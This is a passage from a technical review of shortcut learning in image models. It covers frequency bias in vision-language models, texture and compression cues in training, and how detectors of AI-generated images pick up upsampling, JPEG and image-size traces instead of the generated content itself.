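Pretraining on more data does not remove invisible cues. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that linear classifiers could recover images' compression settings and camera details from encoders' outputs far more often than chance. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, retained more of this information than encoders of the same architectures pretrained on the standard version. But compression settings are also more closely linked to labels in the larger dataset, and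 the training methods differed slightly, so the difference may not come from dataset size alone.

To test that link, the researchers trained ResNet-50 with CLIP's objective on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The sets differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the subjects photographed. The stronger the correlation, the more camera differences interfered with matching pictures by content. Architecture, objective and dataset size were the same for all three sets, but the mix of subjects differed. A larger dataset will therefore preserve an invisible cue if it still helps to predict the labels or captions.

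### Images that combine two objects

Another way to measure whether a model relies more on low or high frequencies is to test it on images that combine the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another, such as a shark and a clock. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The models chose the best description from 16 classes, and the researchers measured how often the answer matched the low-frequency object, excluding answers that matched neither object.

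For the main test, they used 1,680 pictures of 448 by 448 pixels and set the cutoff at 15% of the highest frequency in each direction, or about 34 cycles per image. Gemma-4-E4B chose the low-frequency object 42.1% of the time, Gemma-4-12B 44.1%, Qwen3.5-9B 55.8% and InternVL3.5-8B 60.4%. It would be natural to conclude that Gemma prefers high frequencies and the other two prefer low ones. The researchers then repeated the test on the same four models with other cutoffs:

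| Cutoff, share of highest frequency | Cycles per image, about | Answers matching the low-frequency object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | At most 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 34 | 42.1–60.4% |
| 0.3 | 67 | 92.7–96.4% |
| 0.5 and above | 112 or more | At least 99.9% |

At a cutoff of 0.05, every model chose the high-frequency object at least 98.7% of the time, and at 0.3 every model preferred the low-frequency object. Moving the cutoff changed how often models chose the high-frequency object by more than 90 percentage points, while models differed by at most 18 points at 0.15. A claim that a model "prefers high frequencies" therefore means little unless it states the cutoff. Models can still be compared at a shared cutoff, but among the cutoffs tested, they differed substantially only at 0.15.

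Even at a shared cutoff, the models may receive the image in different forms. Gemma-4 lets the user limit the number of tokens per image, and with fewer tokens each one covers a larger area. Gavrikov and colleagues varied this limit in Gemma-4-E4B without changing its weights, in one of the best-controlled comparisons in the literature. The share of low-frequency answers rose from 42.1% with a limit of 1,120 tokens to 60.5% with 280 and 80.5% with 70, reversing the model's preference. Wolff and colleagues saw a consistent pattern in CLIP models, where blur affected those with 14-pixel patches more than those with 32-pixel patches.

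Parameter count mattered much less. Within the Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families, the preference stayed fairly stable from about 1 billion parameters up to 27 billion and 38 billion, respectively. These totals include the language model, so they are a poor measure of the size of the part that processes the image.

People chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time at the main cutoff, more often than any model at its default settings. They viewed the pictures on mobile devices, so this figure depends on viewing conditions as well as the cutoff.

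Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B can use both low-frequency and high-frequency features, whichever they prefer by default. When 32 trained tokens were added to their image input, with the models' own weights unchanged, they chose the low-frequency object about 99% of the time or the high-frequency object 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the tokens.

### Cues that are reliable early in training

The order of the training data could also affect which cues a network uses. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by laying one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 picture and varying how often the texture matched the object's class. With ten classes, a 10% match rate makes the texture useless as a cue, and a 100% match rate makes it a perfect one. In the test pictures, the texture never matched the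 object's class.

One experiment trained simple classifiers on seven fixed image representations, six of them from pretrained networks. Another trained two convolutional networks from scratch, then fine-tuned them on pictures in which the texture strongly predicted the label:

| Texture matches class in early training | Fixed representations: correct object | Fixed representations: texture's class | From scratch: correct object | After one pass of fine-tuning: correct object |
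|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The images and models are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the texture's reliability. On the fixed representations, the largest change came between 75% and 100% reliability. Gradient starvation, which Şirin and colleagues cite for texture tasks, would explain this, because only a perfectly reliable texture leaves almost no errors to learn from.

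Early training with unreliable textures gave no lasting protection against reliance on texture. One pass of fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network classified images entirely by texture. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a dataset with a strong shortcut may therefore undo its earlier resistance to shortcuts.

Degrading the pictures did not help while the texture still matched the class, and accuracy on the fixed representations was only 5.6%. The choice of architecture also helped little when the shortcut was strong. In a simpler task with artificial shapes, a small convolutional network and a small transformer both followed the texture, identifying the conflicting shape only 5.6% and 3.8% of the time, respectively. The textures in these experiments were visible, so the results apply to imperceptible cues only by analogy.

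### Blur, noise and style augmentation

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet without outside data but by different methods, including augmentation. They measured high-frequency bias as accuracy on high-pass images divided by accuracy on ordinary images, averaged over four cutoffs. To their surprise, a stronger high-frequency bias correlated with better generalization. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once the architecture was fixed. The 48 training methods still differ in many ways, so the correlation with high-frequency bias doesn't show that using high frequencies caused the better results.

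Style augmentation is meant to make networks rely on shape. Among the 48 networks, some of which were trained on stylised images, those that relied more on shape were less accurate on ordinary images. Removing texture cues can also leave a network with a different shortcut. This seems to have happened for Siamese cats in the ResNet-18 that Shunxin Wang and colleagues trained on stylised images.

Common augmentations differ in which frequencies they help a network use. Bai and colleagues trained vision transformers with one augmentation at a time. Accuracy was 76.7% without any augmentation and rose to 80.8% with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. It rose to 79.9% with Mixup, which blends two pictures, and to 78.8% with RandAugment, which applies random transformations such as rotations. CutMix also ranked first on low-pass images, followed by Mixup and then RandAugment,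 but this order was reversed on high-pass images.

Blur has different effects in training and in testing. Wolff and colleagues cite earlier networks that were trained on blurred images and had an error consistency with people well below 0.2. The CLIP model tested on blurred images reached 0.37. The models differ, so the timing of the blur may not explain the whole gap. Training with noise can also make a network rely more on shape. In earlier work, a ResNet-50 trained with the kind of noise used for image generators followed shape 78% of the time. A standard ResNet-101 reached 80% without retraining when its test images were blurred.

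*FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule for DINOv2 whose first stage emphasises coarse image components. The trained model made fewer errors than the baseline under noise in most frequency bands, but it was more vulnerable to noise in the middle-to-high range.

Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different combinations of augmentations to test whether they reduce sensitivity to camera and compression traces. Gaussian blur made the network less sensitive to compression and other processing, but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced its sensitivity to both kinds of trace. DINOv2 uses the same combination, so its low sensitivity to these traces may come from augmentation as much as from training without labels. With such augmentations, the ResNet's accuracy rose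 from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch.

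## Upsampling traces and compression cues in detectors of AI-generated images

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, a detector of AI-generated images must pick up faint traces, because generated pictures can look just like photographs. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) report in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* that accuracy peaked at about 75% on a website that asks visitors which of two faces is real.

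The designer of a detector for AI-generated images wants it to use an invisible cue, so people's inability to see that cue is not a problem. But the real and generated images used for training often also differ in invisible ways that have nothing to do with generation, such as signs of file compression.

### How enlarging a grid leaves a trace

Most image generators produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it, often by doubling its width and height several times. Each doubling leaves gaps between the existing values. One method, transposed convolution, fills them with zeros and then applies a learned filter. Another method uses interpolation to fill them with copies or averages of neighbouring values, and then applies a learned filter.

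Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, worked out what these methods do to the spectrum of a single row of pixels. Suppose the row $a$ has $N$ values and the spectrum $\hat a$. The inserted zeros add nothing to the sum in the Fourier transform, so the longer row has the spectrum

$$\hat a^{\text{up}}_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\, e^{-2\pi i\,(2j)k/(2N)}=\hat a_{k \bmod N}.$$

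The old spectrum repeats, and the second copy fills the high frequencies that the short row could not hold.

For example, the row 4, 2, 0, 2 is one smooth wave around an average of 2. The table gives the strength of each frequency, starting with zero cycles, before and after doubling the row's length. In the longer rows, the fifth number gives the strength of the finest wave, which has four cycles, and the last three numbers mirror the second to fourth.

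| Method | Row | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 8, 4, 0, 4 |
| Insert zeros | 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4 |
| Repeat each value | 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 16, 7.4, 0, 3.1, 0, 3.1, 0, 7.4 |
| Average the neighbours | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 16, 6.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 1.2, 0, 6.8 |
| Ideal smooth wave | 4, 3.4, 2, 0.6, 0, 0.6, 2, 3.4 | 16, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 |

Zero insertion makes the entry for the finest wave as large as the one for average brightness. Repeating each value removes the finest wave but leaves entries of 3.1 on either side of it. Averaging leaves entries of only 1.2 there but also weakens the genuine wave from 8 to 6.8.

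Durall and colleagues therefore predicted that zero insertion would leave too much high-frequency energy and interpolation too little. They found both effects in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The learned filter after each enlargement could in principle correct the spectrum. A single filter 3 pixels wide did not, even when the training loss penalised the spectral error, but three filters 5 pixels wide greatly reduced the error.

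### Detectors of GAN images, 2020–2021

The leading image generators at the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to recognise its output. Durall and colleagues found spectral distortions in the output of four GANs that used transposed convolution. They reduced each image to a curve of power against frequency and gave the curve to a simple classifier, which reached up to 100% accuracy on public benchmarks of generated faces.

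Frank and colleagues found grid-like patterns in the average spectra of pictures from several GANs. They then trained a linear classifier to separate face photographs from pictures made by StyleGAN, a well-known GAN. It was 75.8% accurate with pixel values as input and 100% accurate with frequencies. The gain probably comes from putting the frequency coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which lets the classifier respond to a wave's strength wherever its stripes fall. The cosine transform that produced the coefficients can't explain the gain by itself, because it is linear, and a linear classifier could reproduce its effect by choosing different pixel weights.

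To test whether upsampling caused the patterns, they trained three versions of StyleGAN that differed only in how they enlarged the grid, and trained linear classifiers on the results:

| Upsampling | Accuracy from pixels | Accuracy from frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest value | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Smooth with a small filter | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Smooth with a larger filter | 52.6% | 84.2% |

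Smoother upsampling weakened the trace, as the worked example predicts, but did not remove it. A small convolutional network could still separate real from generated images perfectly. Frank and colleagues expected their method to remain usable because every GAN must turn a small representation into a large image.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, tested whether CNN-based image generators inherently produce excess energy at the highest frequencies. They changed only the last upsampling step, because earlier layers work on grids too coarse to represent those frequencies. They trained three kinds of GAN, each with 13 versions of that step. All 15 setups with zero insertion produced the excess, while 22 of the 24 with interpolation avoided it, and image quality was comparable. A published detector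 that relied on the highest frequencies failed on images from the modified generators.

The excess energy therefore comes from one design choice. Frank and colleagues still found a detectable grid in images from StyleGANs that used interpolation, but this doesn't contradict the result. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged the spectrum over all directions and compared the curves by eye, which could hide narrow peaks. Unlike them, Durall and colleagues saw a lack of fine detail after interpolation, possibly because their small autoencoder only minimised squared error, which favours smooth output, whereas a GAN's second network can reject blurry pictures.

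### Diffusion models and newer decoders

Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, then replaced GANs as the leading generators. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) looked for traces left by ten generators, including GANs, diffusion models and related designs. They took 1,000 pictures from each generator, subtracted the visible content with a denoising filter, and averaged what was left. Averaging cancels random noise but preserves any pattern that the generator leaves in every picture.

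The spectra had strong peaks for three diffusion models (GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion) and much weaker ones for two others (ADM and DALL·E 2). The researchers also trained the best available detector on pictures from a single generator and tested it on resized and compressed pictures from others. These are its AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Test pictures | Trained on ProGAN, a GAN | Trained on Latent Diffusion |
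|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| ADM | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Among the diffusion models, the two with weak peaks were the hardest to detect. The detector trained on ProGAN had an AUC of 0.94 on Stable Diffusion images but was only 58% accurate, because the threshold that suited ProGAN was wrong for Stable Diffusion.

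*Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), a later study by much the same group, linked the position of the peaks to upsampling. A latent diffusion model generates a small grid of numbers, and a decoder enlarges it into a picture. When the decoder enlarged the grid by a factor of 4, the peaks lay at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, as they do for any pattern that repeats every four pixels. With a factor of 8, they lay at multiples of 1/8.

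The study also found a trace that came from JPEG compression rather than upsampling. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the frequencies in each block, which leaves a faint grid. Two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs had learned to reproduce this grid, because every photograph in that training set was a JPEG file of the same quality. The same two types of model did not produce it when trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible.

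By 2026, researchers were looking for a trace that does not depend on how a generator enlarges its grid. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that some generators produce too much high-frequency energy overall and others too little. But at the very end of the spectrum, power rises again in generated pictures, while in photographs it keeps falling. They found this rise in GANs, diffusion models, autoregressive models (which build a picture piece by piece) and photographs reconstructed by autoencoders. They measured it as

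$$\Delta=\log_{10}S(1)-\min_{\rho\ge\rho_0}\log_{10}S(\rho),$$

where $S(\rho)$ is the average power at frequency $\rho$, the highest frequency is 1, and $\rho_0$ marks the start of the high-frequency range. If power falls all the way to the end, $\Delta$ is 0.

They attribute the rise to the nonlinear activations between a network's layers. A convolution can strengthen or weaken the frequencies in its input but cannot create new ones. A nonlinear function can. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

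$$\cos^2(kt)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2kt).$$

This could push energy towards the finest frequencies when repeated over many layers. When the researchers replaced the activations in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder with a function that leaves its input unchanged, the rise almost disappeared. Replacing the trained weights with random ones also weakened it considerably.

These experiments indicate that the activations are necessary for the rise, but they don't rule out a role for upsampling. An autoencoder trained with activations presumably works badly without them, so removing them may have changed its whole output. The mathematical analysis leaves out upsampling and treats the signal as continuous. A wave too fine for a pixel grid shows up as a coarser one, so the analysis doesn't fully explain why energy collects at the very end of the spectrum.

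Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EviDet*, argue that a fixed description of upsampling traces works less well once generators change how they enlarge images or refine the result. In their comparison, a detector that learns from frequencies was 78% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 57% accurate on the newer Flux.1, though newer images may also be harder to detect for other reasons. The paper calls an observable trace in an image an artefact, and calls a trace evidence if suppressing it changes the detector's answer. Many detectors turned out to use traces that their designers had not intended.

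### File format and image size as unintended cues

GenImage, a large benchmark for detectors, combines photographs from ImageNet with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly of quality 96 out of 100, while the generated pictures are PNG files, which preserve every pixel value. A detector can therefore score well by recognising JPEG compression.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested whether detectors use JPEG compression as a sign that a picture is real. When they compressed generated pictures, ResNet-50 detectors classified many more of them as real, but compression could also have erased the generators' traces. Real photographs have no such traces, so they then compressed photographs of faces that had been PNG files. A detector trained on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs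 as real. This rose to 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, so the detector was using compression as a cue.

Image size was a second cue. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. The detectors resize every image to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that vary with the amount of resizing. Detectors were generally worst on photographs about the same size as the generated pictures they had trained on.

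Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on photographs and generated pictures of similar size and the same JPEG quality. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer, although the matched training sets had less than a quarter as many images. With the matched sets, accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, probably because the two generators' shared output size had inflated the earlier score.

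Data augmentation can introduce a similar cue. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) examined a leading detector trained on random crops resized to 256 pixels. The generated images were all 256 pixels wide, so resizing could only enlarge their crops. Many of the photographs were larger, so resizing shrank many of their crops. This augmentation was meant to make the detector robust to resizing, but the detector's output changed when the same image was saved at a different resolution.

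Format bias can also distort evaluations of detectors that require no training. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a score based on the assumption that an autoencoder reconstructs generated images more accurately than photographs. On 1,500 images from GenImage, heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one version of the score, raising its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. The photographs were already JPEG files, so further compression affected the two groups differently.

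When Zhou and Wang first saved every image as a JPEG of quality 95, the increase was half as large, with the score rising from 0.749 to 0.760. Almost all of the remaining increase came from BigGAN, whose small images interact oddly with compression. Another version of the score got worse under compression with or without this correction, so the apparent benefit of compression was not general.

The audit also included a score based on how much adding noise changes an image's features. At one noise level, its AUC was 0.93 for BigGAN but 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is worse than guessing. This reversal remained after the format correction. A cue can therefore rank real and generated images in the wrong order for a new generator, even when file format is not the cause.

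### Matching real and generated images

Choosing photographs and generated pictures of similar size and format still leaves differences in content. Rajan and colleagues avoided these by making the "generated" training images from the photographs themselves. They passed each photograph $x$ through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, without generating anything new:

$$x_{\text{fake}}=\phi_{\text{dec}}\big(\phi_{\text{enc}}(x)\big).$$

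The encoder $\phi_{\text{enc}}$ compresses the photograph and the decoder $\phi_{\text{dec}}$ reconstructs it. The two images have the same content and size, so the detector has to learn the decoder's traces. Every picture from the full generator passes through the same decoder and should carry similar traces. The researchers trained a detector on about 179,000 such pairs, and it matched or outperformed the best existing ones on several latent diffusion models. Another version, trained only on abstract computer graphics and their reconstructions, also worked on natural-looking pictures. This supports the idea that the detector learns the difference within each pair rather than what photographs look like.

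Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) later extended the idea in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. Their method, B-Free, reconstructs photographs with Stable Diffusion and adds versions in which the model has replaced part of the picture. They report better accuracy and robustness than earlier detectors across 27 generators.

An autoencoder loses some fine detail, so even when the images in a pair match in content and size, a detector could learn to call any sufficiently sharp image real. Dual Data Alignment therefore matches the frequency content of each pair as well as the pixels.

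*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reproduced the matched-training method of Rajan and colleagues and found that a detector trained on one autoencoder's reconstructions works on images from generators that use that autoencoder but performs poorly on images from other generators.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, call this problem artefact bias. They trained one detector on autoencoder reconstructions and another on photographs they had degraded and then restored with a GAN. The first did better on images from diffusion models and the second on images from GANs. A single detector trained on both kinds of data did not consistently combine their strengths.

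They blame conflicting training signals. However, the two kinds of image pushed the network's weights in opposite directions in only 14 of 50 batches, and the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.015. The signals were therefore mostly unrelated rather than opposed, so the evidence for a conflict is weak. Their solution is to train two networks separately and then learn how to combine them.

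Detectors may still learn unknown shortcuts after researchers remove the known ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, infer this from how quickly a detector's training loss falls, to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps, but a genuine generator trace could be just as easy to learn. Their better evidence is that adding small random changes to the detector's internal features improved its results on images from generators it was not trained on. This suggests that some of what it had learned was too specific to the training images.

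### Whether detectors find the generated region

Inpainting replaces part of a photograph with generated content. A detector should recognise the result from the new content, but it could also use slight changes in the unedited parts, which occur because latent diffusion models usually pass the whole picture through the autoencoder.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, separated the two cues. They collected 30,000 photographs and made two edited versions of each. One was the ordinary inpainted picture. The other had exactly the same generated region, but the original pixels everywhere else. A detector that relies on the generated region should do equally well on both. All images went through the same JPEG compression, so file format could not give the answer away. The table shows accuracy on an equal mix of photographs and edited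 pictures, where guessing gives 50%, and the share of edited pictures that each detector found:

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary inpainting | Accuracy, original background | Edited pictures found, original background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector from 2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
| Dual Data Alignment | 97.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.4% |

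Two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%. The CLIP classifier barely declined, only because it had already hardly worked on ordinary inpainting.

Further tests point to the autoencoder as the cause. The frequency-based detector classified 91% of real photographs as generated after they had passed through the autoencoder. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed the detector's output by only about one percentage point. The autoencoder alone reproduced 97% of the change in the background's spectrum.

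The researchers attribute the change to what the autoencoder learns to do. If it minimises squared error, its best reconstruction is the average of all images that share the same compressed code. Averaging removes random detail that the code doesn't record, such as noise from the camera's sensor. The decoded picture then has less high-frequency energy overall, though energy can still rise slightly at the very highest frequencies.

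B-Free did better than the researchers suggest. They say it collapsed to 56%, or near chance, on the 76% of pictures where the edit covered at most a fifth of the image. That figure fits the share of edited pictures B-Free detected. It can't be accuracy, since 56% accuracy on three-quarters of the pictures is incompatible with 81.1% overall. B-Free labeled only about 3% of real photographs as edited, so detecting 56% of small edits is far better than guessing. Its training on partly edited pictures may have helped.

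In a study with 153 people, accuracy was 63.8% on ordinary inpainting and 56.2% when the background was original, so some people evidently also noticed the trace outside the edited region. Training detectors on both kinds of edited picture, or training them to locate the edit, improved them slightly.

### Which cues come from generation

These cues differ in where they come from and in what happens to them when generators change:

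| Cue | Origin | When generators change |
|---|---|---|
| Excess energy at the highest frequencies | Generation, mainly zero insertion in the last upsampling step | Mostly disappears with interpolation |
| Regular peaks in the spectrum | Generation | Move with the upsampling factor, and are weak in some models |
| Rise at the very end of the spectrum | Generation, apparently nonlinear activations | Persists in the kinds of generator tested by 2026 |
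| Traces of one autoencoder | Any use of that autoencoder | Often fail to help with a different autoencoder |
| JPEG grid copied from training photographs | Data collection for the generator | Depends on the new training set |
| JPEG files for photographs only | Data collection for the detector | Remains until someone matches the formats |
| Differences in size and resizing | Data collection and fixed output sizes | Change with the output size |

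The origin of a cue is not enough to determine whether it is a shortcut. Of the four tests of legitimacy, upsampling traces pass the ones for cause and the designer's intention, but they can fail when the generator changes. File format passes only the test on new images from the same source.

The autoencoder's trace is harder to classify, because whether it is a shortcut depends on what the detector is for. Rajan and colleagues deliberately label reconstructed photographs "fake" because they want to recognise the decoder. A detector trained this way is right to flag the untouched background of an inpainted picture. But for an editor checking whether a photographed event really happened, the trace is a shortcut, because it can also appear in photographs whose content nobody has altered.
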